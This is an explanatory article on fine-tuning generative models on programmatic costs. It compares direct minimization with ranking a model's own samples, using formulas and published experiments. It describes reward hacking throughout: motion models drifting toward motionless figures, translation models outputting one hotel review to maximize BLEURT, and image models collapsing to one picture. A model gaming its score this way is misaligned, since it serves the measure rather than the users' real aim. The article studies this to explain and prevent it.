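# Why ranking a model's own samples resists degenerate solutions that direct cost minimization finds

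## Two ways to train a model on the same cost

A generative model produces text, images, routes or movements by sampling, so the same request can lead to many different outputs. After initial training on examples, developers often train the model further to improve a particular property of its outputs. If a program can measure that property, the number it computes can serve as the training signal. This number is the programmatic cost, and lower is better. The score is the negative of this cost.

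Developers can train a model on a cost in two ways. They can minimize the cost directly, using its size or gradient to determine each change to the model, or they can sample several outputs from the model, rank them by cost, and train on the order alone. These procedures are more alike than their names suggest. Direct minimization has a poor reputation because it often produces outputs that score very well but are useless. Ranking a model's own samples is supposed to resist this, even though it uses the same flawed cost.

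### A cost that a motionless figure satisfies

A text-to-motion model turns a sentence, such as "a person walks forward and waves", into the movement of a human figure, represented as a list of body positions. *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* (Izadpanah, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 joints at 30 frames a second, so a ten-second clip is a list of 19,800 numbers. The aim is a natural motion that does what the sentence describes. Nobody has a formula for that, and *HY-Motion 1.0* (2025), which presents a large text-to-motion model, calls writing one intractable. Developers therefore write formulas for parts of it.

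One such piece is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A program estimates it from differences between successive joint positions, and abrupt starts and stops push it up. Another is foot sliding, the skating look of a figure whose planted foot drifts along the floor. The formula in *OmniMoGen* (2025), written as a cost, is

$$\text{sliding} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{i} c_i^t\,\lVert \dot p_i^t\rVert^2$$

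where $T$ is the number of frames, $i$ runs over both ankles and both toes, $c_i^t$ indicates whether that joint is touching the ground in frame $t$, and $\dot p_i^t$ is its horizontal velocity.

If the figure stands still, every velocity and acceleration is zero, so jerk and sliding are both zero, which is the best value either can take, and no walk can match it. A motionless figure is a degenerate solution, meaning an output that scores very well but fails the true aim. Raising a score through this kind of flaw without improving the work is usually called reward hacking.

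A model can exploit the flaw by slowing a motion down, without stopping it completely. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (2026), an audit of smoothness measures for robot demonstrations, points out that slowing a motion lowers every acceleration along its path. Playing the same path at half speed cuts jerk to an eighth and the sliding cost to a quarter. Almost any motion can therefore be given a lower cost by bringing it closer to stillness. The cost also keeps falling after the motion becomes as smooth as a human's. On a related measure of jitter, *MotionRFT* (2026) reports 0.0219 for recorded human motion and 0.0101 for a standard generator before fine-tuning, so the generator was already smoother than people are. *AnimateCanvas* (2026) treats foot and jitter measures as proxies and warns that reduced motion can lower them.

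### Minimizing the cost directly

Jerk is a smooth function of the joint positions, so calculus gives the direction in which to change each position to lower it. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, showed how to carry such a gradient back through the entire sampling procedure of a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *EasyTune*, brought the approach to text-to-motion models. Their reward was a learned measure of how well motion and text match, but the algebra is the same for jerk:

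$$\frac{\partial\,\text{cost}}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial\,\text{cost}}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}$$

The first factor is how the cost changes with the motion $x$, and the second is how the motion changes with the model's weights $\theta$. Neither factor measures whether the altered motion still looks like a person walking.

Some costs have no useful gradient. *PhysMoDPO* (Zhang, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) measures sliding by counting frames in which a foot is below a height threshold and moving above a speed threshold. A small change to the motion usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The paper also computes its scores after a physics simulator has tried to execute the motion, and differentiating through the simulator is hard.

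Reinforcement learning gets around the problem. The developer samples motions from the model, computes each one's score, and changes the weights to make high-scoring motions more likely. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the update is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \bar r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $x$ is now the prompt, $y$ a sampled output, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model produces it, and $\bar r$ the score after subtracting a typical value. Samples with above-average scores become more probable and the rest less so. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each score with those of other samples for the same prompt and divides by their spread. *OmniMoGen* and *HY-Motion 1.0* both use GRPO or a close variant to reduce foot sliding.

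Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, as ranking does. So does the gradient method of Tan and colleagues, which evaluates its reward on motions that the current model generates. Training only on the model's own samples therefore cannot fully explain why ranking behaves better, although people often say it does.

Direct minimization can also adjust a single output at test time without changing the model. *PARC* (2025), a system for training simulated characters, repairs generated motions by minimizing a loss with a jerk term and a term that keeps the result near the original. The jerk term applies only above 1,000 m/s³, so it does not reward making a motion ever stiller. Without some restraint, this method can easily produce bad motions. Karunratanakul, Preechakul and colleagues (2023) observe in *Optimizing Diffusion Noise Can Serve As Universal Motion Priors* that gradient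 descent on the motion itself often gives implausible results, because most lists of numbers of the right length do not encode a plausible motion. They instead adjust the noise from which a frozen diffusion model generates the motion. Every candidate must then pass through the model, which helps keep the results close to what the model would generate, an advantage one might have credited to ranking.

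### Using only the order

The simplest ranking method is best-of-n, which draws n samples from the model and keeps only the one with the best score. It doesn't change the model's weights. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the winning samples, the method becomes what *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) calls rejection sampling. The book reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more samples per prompt.

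Lambert also describes a variant that picks the best samples across all prompts together. With a jerk cost that would be a mistake, because the training set would fill up with samples of people sitting and standing. Ranking within each prompt compares walks with other walks, but it would still select a frozen figure if the model happened to produce one for a walking prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also learns from the samples that lose. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for pairs of answers that people had compared, but a program can make the comparisons instead. Zhang and colleagues generate 12 motions for each text prompt and form pairs in which the winner beats the loser on every score, including foot sliding and agreement with the text. They include the text score partly to keep static motions from winning.

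Take a better and a worse sample for the same prompt. Let $\rho_w$ be the better sample's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the starting model, and let $\rho_l$ be the same ratio for the worse sample. The DPO loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_w-\beta\log\rho_l\big)$$

The starting model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in later formulas, is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. These probabilities are hard to compute for diffusion models, so researchers use an adapted form of the loss for them, but the same reasoning applies.

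Suppose two walks have costs of 3 and 5, and $\beta=0.1$. At first the trained model and the starting model are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the walk with cost 3 and halves the probability of the walk with cost 5, the expression in the brackets becomes $0.1\times(\log 2-\log\tfrac12)=0.139$, and the loss drops to 0.626.

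The costs 3 and 5 affect that calculation only by determining which walk ranks first. Costs of 4.99 and 5, or 0 and 5, would have given the same loss and gradient.

The strength of the push on a pair is proportional to $\sigma$ of the bracketed expression with its sign reversed, which has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.465. For it to fall to 0.1, the odds of the better walk over the worse must have grown by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. With $\beta=1$, a factor of 9 would be enough. The larger factor is less implausible for outputs made of hundreds of small choices, because the probabilities of those choices multiply. At a low $\beta$, then, DPO will keep pushing for a very long time unless someone stops the training.

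The loss is again 0.626 if the better walk becomes half as likely and the worse one an eighth as likely, because it depends only on the ratio between the two changes. The probability that both walks lose goes to outputs that no one ranked. Lambert calls this preference displacement and describes it as a known weakness of DPO whose practical effect is still unclear. To guard against drift, Zhang and colleagues add an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the winning motions, which directly raises their probability. An extra loss like this, which ties the model to demonstrations or to its good samples, is called an anchor term.

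### On-policy samples and distance from the starting model

An on-policy sample is an output drawn from the model being trained, in its current state. Outputs from an earlier version, another model or a person are off-policy. Standard DPO is less on-policy than reinforcement learning because Rafailov and colleagues sample their pairs once, from the starting model, and the pairs become off-policy as soon as training changes the weights. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes DPO as an offline method and REINFORCE as an on-policy one. Developers can make DPO more on-policy by working in rounds, drawing and ranking new samples from the updated model each time. DPO can be combined with ranking the model's own samples, but the two are separate choices. For the language models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, Lambert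 reports, the preferred answers came from one outside model and the rejected answers from a much smaller one.

Whichever recipe developers use, they need a measure of how far training has moved the model. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\rho(y)\big]$$

where $\rho(y)$ is an output's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model, as in the DPO loss. The divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the trained model's outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the trained model produces only the kind of motion that the starting model produced once in twenty samples, in otherwise unchanged proportions, the divergence is $\log 20$, or 3.0 nats. If it produces only frozen figures, and the starting model froze once in a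 million samples, the divergence is 13.8 nats. Concentrating on what used to be rare is expensive by this measure.

That suggests a brake. The KL-penalized objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the score. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the outputs on which a learned reward is accurate, and it preserves variety. A programmatic cost is never inaccurate in that sense, since the program computes jerk correctly for any motion whatever. What weakens away from ordinary motions is the link between low jerk and good movement.

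The penalty discourages collapse but does not rule it out. Suppose ordinary motions have an average cost of 5 and frozen ones have a cost of 0. Collapsing entirely onto frozen figures then lowers the average cost by 5 and incurs a penalty of $13.8\beta$, so it beats leaving the model untouched whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.36. The DPO loss uses the same $\beta$ because Rafailov and colleagues derived that loss from this objective. Direct methods can also include the penalty. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) includes KL-penalized versions of both reinforcement learning and gradient-following among its baselines. The penalty is optional in these methods, and Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have dropped it as their rewards became harder to exploit.

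### Where the recipes differ

| Recipe | Where the candidates come from | What the update or choice takes from the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Following the gradient | The current model | Its slope at each sample |
| Reinforcement learning | The current model, or a recent version | Its size, usually relative to other samples |
| Adjusting one output | Successive edits of that output | Its slope |
| Best-of-n | The model as it stands | Order |
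| Fine-tuning on the best sample | The starting model, or the latest one if developers resample | Order |
| DPO on ranked samples | The starting model, or the latest one if developers resample | Order |

Ranking only chooses among the model's own samples, so it can't select a frozen figure that never appears among them. Direct cost minimization follows the gradient of the cost, which can point from a good walk toward a frozen figure.

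Training recipes differ in how much of the score they use. For example, four walks might have costs of 10, 9, 8 and 7, and a nearly frozen figure with a cost of 1 might then replace the last. Reinforcement learning that subtracts the group's average score gives the best sample a weight of 1.5 before the replacement and 6 after it. GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation, gives it 1.34 and then 1.70. A DPO pair made of the best and worst samples has the same loss in both cases. GRPO therefore discards much of the score information that ranking discards, but it still responds to the outlier.

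The table doesn't show what anchors the model, which can be a KL penalty, the frozen reference inside the DPO loss, a fine-tuning term on good samples, or nothing. Developers can use most of these with either family, and they can also choose how long to train. A short run at a low learning rate with a riskier method may do less damage than a long run with a safer one. According to Tan and colleagues, existing gradient-based methods rely on techniques such as early stopping, and Lambert recalls that DPO became popular only after people discovered that it needed surprisingly low learning rates.

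Published recipes tend to change several of these things together. *HY-Motion 1.0* first applies DPO to human preferences, then trains on its foot-sliding penalty with a variant of GRPO. Zhang and colleagues use DPO with their sliding score and a text-matching score, drawing fresh samples in each round and adding a fine-tuning anchor. Their method differs from plain minimization of jerk in the candidates, the way the score is used, the anchor, the amount of training and the cost itself. If it gave a better result, we couldn't tell which of these differences had kept the figure moving.

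## How direct minimization ends in degenerate solutions

If a developer minimizes jerk alone and the model is flexible enough to learn any behavior, the fully trained model will produce only motionless figures. The same argument applies to any score.

Let $r^*(x)$ be the best score that any output can get for the prompt $x$. The average score of a model $\pi$ is then

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]&=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\\&\le\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r^*(x)\\&=r^*(x)\end{aligned}$$

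The second line holds because no output scores above $r^*(x)$, and the third because probabilities add up to 1. The two sides are equal only if every output the model ever produces has the best score. If only one output has that score, the best model produces it every time, so its distribution is a point mass.

This argument involves neither the quality nor the variety of the output. If one walk has a cost of 3 and another has a cost of 3.001, the best model never produces the second. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) states the result for image generators, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states it for language models.

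The result describes the optimum, but a real training run may stop well short of it, because a network can't set the probability of each output separately and developers train for a limited time. Experiments are needed to measure how far real models move toward the point mass.

### Translation models that learned a hotel review

An early and extreme case comes from machine translation. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on human translations between English and German, Chinese or Finnish. They then fine-tuned the models on one of six automatic metrics at a time.

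Most such metrics compare a translation with a reference translation written by a person. BLEU, the oldest of the six, counts the words and short phrases the two share. BLEURT is a neural network trained to predict human ratings, and its scores match those ratings better than BLEU's do.

The fine-tuning method, minimum risk training, lowers the expected loss over a set of candidate translations:

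$$\text{risk}=\sum_{y\in C(x)}P(y\mid x)\,\Delta(y)$$

Here $C(x)$ is the set of 12 candidates for the source sentence $x$, $P(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability for candidate $y$, and $\Delta(y)$ is the candidate's loss under the metric. The model generates the candidates by beam search, which builds several sentences in parallel and keeps the most probable ones.

When Yan and colleagues optimized BLEURT for translation from English to German, BLEURT rose by 15% and BLEU fell to zero. The model translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences into the same German hotel review, which praises the location and staff and includes the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "helphelpful"). It translated another 386 into the same review with one letter capitalized. BLEURT scores this review at 0.87 when the reference translation is "123", and at 0.83 when it is "May the sunshine always be with you."

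Optimizing BARTScore, which rates a translation by the probability another language model assigns to it, caused a similar collapse in five of the six translation directions. In German-to-English translation, the most frequent output was "Mallorca!" repeated over and over.

The other four metrics, BLEU, BERTScore, COMET and UniTE, did not cause a collapse in any translation direction, and neither did BLEURT for translation into English. The BLEU result is weak evidence, because the researchers had already chosen their starting models by BLEU, and further training on it brought no improvement from English to German. COMET and UniTE, which are neural networks like BLEURT, are better evidence that a model can be trained on a learned metric without collapsing. Training on them lowered BLEU by 3% to 39%, but Yan and colleagues think the translations may have kept the meaning and changed the words.

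The larger drops in BLEU came with longer training. For each run, the researchers kept the version of the model that scored highest on the metric they were optimizing. BLEU had fallen by at least half in every run where that peak came after more than 1,000 training steps, and by at most 39% where it came within 800. The run that produced the hotel review peaked last, at 5,750 steps. Long training may have caused the larger drops, or a metric with a large flaw may keep rising for longer, and we can't tell which from these runs.

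All of these models trained on candidates they had generated themselves, yet they still reached degenerate solutions. Hotel reviews are common in the English–German training data, and Yan and colleagues suggest that this made such sentences easy for the model to produce, whatever the source sentence. The degenerate solution was therefore more likely to appear among the model's samples than a frozen figure that turns up once in a million.

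A model may also reach a degenerate solution gradually. With a variant of BARTScore, the researchers found suffixes that could follow a correct translation without lowering its score. A model can learn to add such a suffix a few words at a time, as long as each new set of candidates comes from the latest version of the model.

Minimum risk training uses the size of each candidate's loss. A ranking would discard this information, and Pref-GRPO, a method for image models, replaces it with win rates. The translation runs can't show whether that change would have helped.

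Adding an anchor term to the objective also helps. Yan and colleagues used the ordinary training loss on human translations as an anchor for the BLEURT objective. When the anchor made up 40% or 60% of the total, BLEU held steady and the neural metrics improved.

Combining BLEURT with a second metric, BERTScore or COMET, also prevented the collapse. The researchers measured collapse by the entropy of the outputs, which reaches its maximum of 11.55 bits when all 3,003 sentences differ. The model trained on BLEURT alone had an entropy of 6.58 bits, the same as if it produced only about 96 different sentences, equally often. Both combinations raised the entropy to the full 11.55 bits. The models trained on them still minimized a cost directly, on the same kind of candidates.

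### Image models that converge on one picture

Clark and colleagues saw a milder collapse in the same year when they trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 by following the gradient of an image score. The score came from a network that rates the beauty of an image from 1 to 10, and they used 45 prompts that each named a common animal. The images improved at first, but with more training the model kept producing nearly the same high-scoring picture.

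They also tried a cost with no learned part. A program compresses the image as a JPEG file, decompresses it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. Minimizing that difference gave images with plain backgrounds and soft shapes. An image of one flat color would lose almost nothing in compression, so it is the degenerate solution here, as the motionless figure is for jerk. Maximizing the difference filled the images with fine texture. When the researchers pushed this too far, the subject began to disappear, and one octopus had more than eight arms.

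Clark and colleagues attribute reward hacking to a gap between what the designers want and what the score measures. They consider an efficient optimizer useful because it finds such gaps quickly. Jena and colleagues reply that deficient scores are not the cause. Maximizing an expected score leads to a point mass whatever the score is, so they consider collapse unavoidable unless something constrains the model.

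The two sides are partly describing different failures. In the translation experiment, the best-scoring output is useless. Asking the model for more variety would only produce more kinds of useless output, so the remedy is a better score or a limit on how strongly the model is optimized for it. With the beauty score, the best-scoring picture may be attractive, but the model produces it for every request. A more accurate measure of a single picture's beauty would not fix that, because an average of individual scores cannot reward variety. Only the first failure is reward hacking in the sense of exploiting flaws in the score, though Jena and colleagues use the term for both.

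Clark and colleagues also note that in their case the beauty score ignores the prompt, so the same picture can score highest for both a bear prompt and a mouse prompt. This defect in the score makes the loss of variety worse.

The results of their attempted repairs fit the algebra well. They first randomly switched off parts of the scoring network during training so that the model could not adapt to one fixed score, but the images collapsed even with 95% switched off. Jena and colleagues explain that switching parts off creates a new score, the average over all the random versions, which also has a best output.

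The second attempt added a reward for differences between images in the same batch. This term depends on pairs of outputs, so the three-line argument no longer applies. Variety increased, but the beauty score dropped and the pictures became overly stylized. The model can exploit this reward too, because odd styles are an easy way to make images differ.

Jena and colleagues looked instead at where in the sampling process the variety disappears. A diffusion model settles the overall composition of an image in its early steps and the fine detail in its late ones, so they used the starting model for the early steps and shifted gradually to the fine-tuned model. This recovered much of the lost variety without any retraining, and at a given score it kept more variety than either a KL penalty or scaling down the fine-tuned weights. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people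 preferred the resulting images to those of the fine-tuned model alone for both quality and variety.

### Whether a KL penalty prevents hacking or delays it

A KL penalty changes the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi give the standard formula for the model that maximizes the penalized score:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Every output the starting model could produce keeps some probability, so the optimum is no longer a point mass.

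It can still come very close to one. In the earlier example, the starting model produced a frozen figure once in a million samples, and freezing lowered the cost from 5 to 0. Under the formula, frozen figures then have about 2% of the probability at $\beta=0.5$ and about 95% at $\beta=0.3$. Weakening the penalty slightly can therefore turn an occasional failure into one that affects nearly every sample.

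In the formula, each output's probability changes by a factor that depends only on its score, so two outputs with the same score keep the relative odds they had in the starting model. This helps when both good and bad outputs can reach a high score, since the good ones were probably more common to begin with. If only bad outputs can reach it, the penalty can keep the average score down but can't make the high-scoring outputs good.

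Recent results with images are consistent with this. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained image generators by reinforcement learning and found that a KL penalty mainly slowed the hacking. Once runs with and without the penalty had reached similar scores, their images showed similar hacking, though this was judged by eye rather than measured. A stronger penalty could have prevented the hacking by keeping the score lower.

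Finding the right penalty strength takes a lot of compute. Jena and colleagues had to train a separate model for every value they tried, at 32 GPU-hours each, and the values did not carry over from one model to another. On one score, Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best at 0.1 and broke down at 10, but the larger Stable Diffusion XL produced good images at 10. Clark and colleagues instead trained without a penalty and then multiplied the weights they had added by a number below 1. When they trained on one model of human preferences and tested on another, this method beat both the KL penalty and early stopping.

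### Several scores at once

A second score can block a shortcut that the first one allows. Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval, a program that checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number and color. Training on GenEval alone led, very early on, to images with the right objects but little or no background. Adding a score that predicts human preferences restored the background and kept the objects.

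With enough training the shortcuts could return, and Liang and colleagues still recommend stopping early. The shortcuts may return because the three-line argument also applies to a sum of scores, which is itself a score with its own best output. Adding scores makes a bad output less likely to rank first, but training still moves the model toward whichever output does.

Combining scores also slows progress on each of them. After 300 rounds of training on GenEval alone, Liang and colleagues' version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.976 on it. After 300 rounds on GenEval, human preference and text–image agreement together, it scored 0.924. The preference score ended at 0.313, compared with 0.364 when it was the only target. Some of the protection from combining scores may therefore come from optimizing each one less.

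### Comparing methods at the same score

A method that raises the score more than another may do more damage for that reason alone. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, reduced this problem by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods and stopping each when its beauty score was close to 6.0. They then compared the models on 12 other measures, four of which appear here.

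| Method | Beauty score (the target) | Variety, higher is better | Image distance (FID), lower is better | ImageReward, higher is better | HPSv2, higher is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.51 | 0.646 | – | 0.916 | 0.280 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.601 | 95.2 | 0.897 | 0.266 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 0.643 | 63.3 | 0.793 | 0.271 |
| D3PO | 5.97 | 0.640 | 72.4 | 0.829 | 0.276 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 0.653 | 49.4 | 0.998 | 0.278 |

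ImageReward and HPSv2 are models trained to predict human preferences. FID measures how far apart two sets of images are. The reference set here is presumably the starting model's images, since that model has no entry.

DDPO uses reinforcement learning on the score alone, while DPOK also uses a KL penalty. At nearly the same beauty score, DPOK kept almost all of the starting model's variety, while DDPO lost some. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a KL penalty only delays degenerate solutions. However, the two methods may differ in other ways, and DPOK did worse on ImageReward.

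D3PO adapts DPO to diffusion models and is the closest method in this comparison to ranking a model's own samples. It did better than DPOK on both preference measures, worse on image distance, and about the same on variety. Learning from pairs did clearly better than plain reinforcement learning on variety, image distance and HPSv2, but had no consistent advantage over reinforcement learning with a penalty.

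SGPO, the paper's own method, is a form of direct optimization built on DDPO, and it had the best results overall. It applies the beauty score only in the middle of sampling, and in the last steps it rewards images for staying close to what the starting model would have produced. Its success is therefore better evidence for limiting drift from the starting model than for ranking samples.

The target of 6.0 is only half a point above the starting model's score, whereas DDPO reached 7.4 in the experiments of Clark and colleagues. This comparison therefore shows the methods at an early stage of damage, well before any of them produces the same picture every time.

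## The view that a model's own samples limit how far it can move

The usual explanation for why ranking resists degenerate solutions is that it can return only what the starting model has produced, so a flaw that is rare in that model's samples can rarely be selected. This argument can be stated exactly, and its proof is very short.

### No output becomes more than n times as likely

Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model produces a particular output $y$ in one draw. Best-of-n can return $y$ only if at least one of the $n$ draws is $y$. The chance of that is at most the sum of the chances for the separate draws, so

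$$P(\text{best-of-}n\text{ returns }y)\;\le\;\underbrace{p+p+\dots+p}_{n\text{ times}}\;=\;np.$$

This proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds for any cost, however badly designed, and would hold even if an adversary picked the winner. It also holds for a set of outputs, such as all frozen figures, with $p$ as the probability of the set.

The exact probabilities come from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, for scores without ties. Let $F$ be the probability that one sample scores no better than $y$, and $F^-$ the probability that it scores strictly worse, so that $F-F^-=p$. Best-of-n returns $y$ when all $n$ samples score no better than $y$ but not all of them score worse:

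$$\begin{aligned}P(\text{best-of-}n\text{ returns }y)&=F^n-(F^-)^n\\&=p\,\big(F^{n-1}+F^{n-2}F^-+\dots+(F^-)^{n-1}\big)\end{aligned}$$

The bracket has $n$ terms, none above 1, so it is at most $n$, which is the same bound as before. Only outputs at the very top of the ranking come close to this bound and become nearly $n$ times as likely. With $n=16$, a rare output in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely than before.

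The bound carries over to harm. Let $h(y)\ge 0$ measure whatever the designers would dislike about an output, including things they never thought to put in the cost. Then

$$\mathbb E_{\text{best-of-}n}[h]\;\le\;\sum_y n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,h(y)\;=\;n\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[h].$$

Expected harm grows at most $n$-fold.

If a model freezes once in a million samples, best-of-16 returns a frozen figure with probability $1-(1-10^{-6})^{16}$, or about one time in 62,500, even though a frozen figure ranks above every walk. A developer who ranks 16 samples for each of 10,000 prompts draws 160,000 motions and has an 85% chance of never seeing a frozen one. In the earlier example, which used the same cost, the best model under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.3$ froze 95% of the time.

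Ranking still improves the score considerably. The highest-scoring of 16 samples outscores a new sample from the starting model up to 16 times in 17.

This protection depends on the flaw being rare. If the starting model produced a frozen figure once in ten samples, one would appear among the 16 about 81% of the time, and it would win whenever it appeared.

### The same limit measured in nats

Researchers often describe how far best-of-n moves a model with the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$. It follows from the probabilities above when no single output is common. Let $u$ be an output's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of outputs at position $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winners:

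$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\,\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du\;=\;\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=16$ this is $2.77-0.94$, or about 1.8 nats. Because the formula grows with the logarithm of $n$, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with distance. The formula doesn't reach 13.8 nats, the divergence of a model that produces only frozen figures, until $n$ is about 2.7 million.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At best, best-of-n always returns the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For best-of-16 that is $480\delta$, which is negligible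 for long texts or motions because any exact output is extremely improbable.

The KL divergence is a weaker guarantee than the $n$-fold bound, although people often quote it as the whole protection. A different model, also 1.8 nats from the starting model but changed only to freeze more often, can freeze in 16.5% of its outputs, about 10,000 times as often as best-of-16. Best-of-n is safe here because it spreads a limited increase in probability over all the outputs near the top of the ranking, which a KL limit alone doesn't require.

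### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a decision rule with the same kind of guarantee. A quantilizer takes a distribution of actions that people trust, sorts the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. The trusted distribution might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's work, states that the expected cost of relying on a quantilizer is at most $1/q$ times that of relying on the trusted distribution. Lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this factor from 10 to 100.

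A model's own samples limit how far it can move for the same reason as in best-of-n. Picking only from the top tenth makes each action there ten times as likely and rules out all others, so no action can gain more than that.

Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this limit on cost. For example, a quantilizer with $q=1/16$ and best-of-16 both make no output more than 16 times as likely, but the quantilizer's picks sit on average at the 97th percentile of the score and best-of-16's at the 94th. The quantilizer makes everything in the top sixteenth 16 times as likely, whereas best-of-16 does this only for the very best outputs and leaves some probability below the top sixteenth. However, the quantilizer moves further from the model's original distribution, by 2.8 nats compared with 1.8.

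Taylor's setting explicitly requires someone to trust the distribution, a requirement that is easy to miss when a developer ranks samples. Trusting a motion model is reasonable if its ordinary walks are good, and the bound then limits how much worse the results can get. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Similarly, in training, the factor applies to one round of ranking, and another round on samples from the updated model can multiply it again.

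### Where a gradient can go

Suppose a motion model's walks differ only in speed, which is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The cost is the square of the speed, as it is for foot sliding. Choosing the lowest-cost walk from 16 samples gives an average speed of about 0.82. Even choosing from a million samples only lowers the average to about 0.51, because the model almost never produces walks much slower than that.

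Suppose the developer instead adjusts the model's average speed $\mu$ by gradient descent. The average cost is $\mu^2+0.01$ and its slope is $2\mu$, so a step of size 0.1 multiplies $\mu$ by 0.8. After 20 steps the average speed is 0.012. The starting model would produce a walk that slow less than once in $10^{22}$ samples. The procedure never needed to sample a motionless figure, because the slope at an ordinary walk was enough to move the model toward one.

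In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes training as making outputs accessible that nobody would ever have found by sampling, whereas best-of-n can return only outputs that were actually sampled. The outputs that training makes accessible were usually possible before, because language models give every possible sequence of words some positive probability.

Wahi also warns against ranking methods only by how far they can move, because a method can move far in a direction where the score is accurate, or barely move and still concentrate on a flaw near its starting point. The hotel review that the translation models learned was probably one of these nearby flaws.

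The $n$-fold bound also doesn't cover fine-tuning. It describes the winning samples, and a network trained on them may not reproduce their distribution. If the network learns "slower is better" from a set of slightly slow walks, it may produce walks slower than any it saw. The bound applies even less to DPO, whose loss can keep changing the model for a very long time and can move probability to outputs that no one ranked. Because the bound is a theorem about best-of-n, for DPO it is only a reason to expect that the training pairs are free of very rare flaws.

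### When good outputs are rare

The bound on how often best-of-n sampling returns rare bad outputs applies equally to rare good ones. If a model produces a convincing backflip once in a million samples, best-of-16 returns one at most once in 62,500 tries. The developer would need about 693,000 samples for an even chance of having at least one backflip to rank.

Ranking therefore works best when good outputs are fairly common and flawed ones are very rare. If a tenth of the samples are good, 44 samples contain a good one 99% of the time and are still very unlikely to contain a one-in-a-million flaw. If good and frozen motions are both one in a million, even the best choice of $n$ returns a good motion only one time in four. A small set probably contains no good motion, and a set large enough to probably contain one probably also contains a frozen motion, which ranks higher.

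The technical name for having good outputs within reach is coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define it by comparing the starting model with a better model $\pi^*$ that one would like to match:

$$C=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

A small $C$ means good coverage. If $\pi^*$ produces only the starting model's good outputs, in the same relative proportions, then $C$ is 10 when those outputs make up a tenth of the starting model's samples and a million when they make up one in a million.

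Huang and colleagues also need a measure of how wrong the score is. They use $\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square difference between the score and the true quality on samples from the starting model, with both on the same scale. Up to constants and a logarithm, they prove that best-of-n falls short of $\pi^*$ in true quality by at most

$$\frac{R\,C}{n}+\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon,$$

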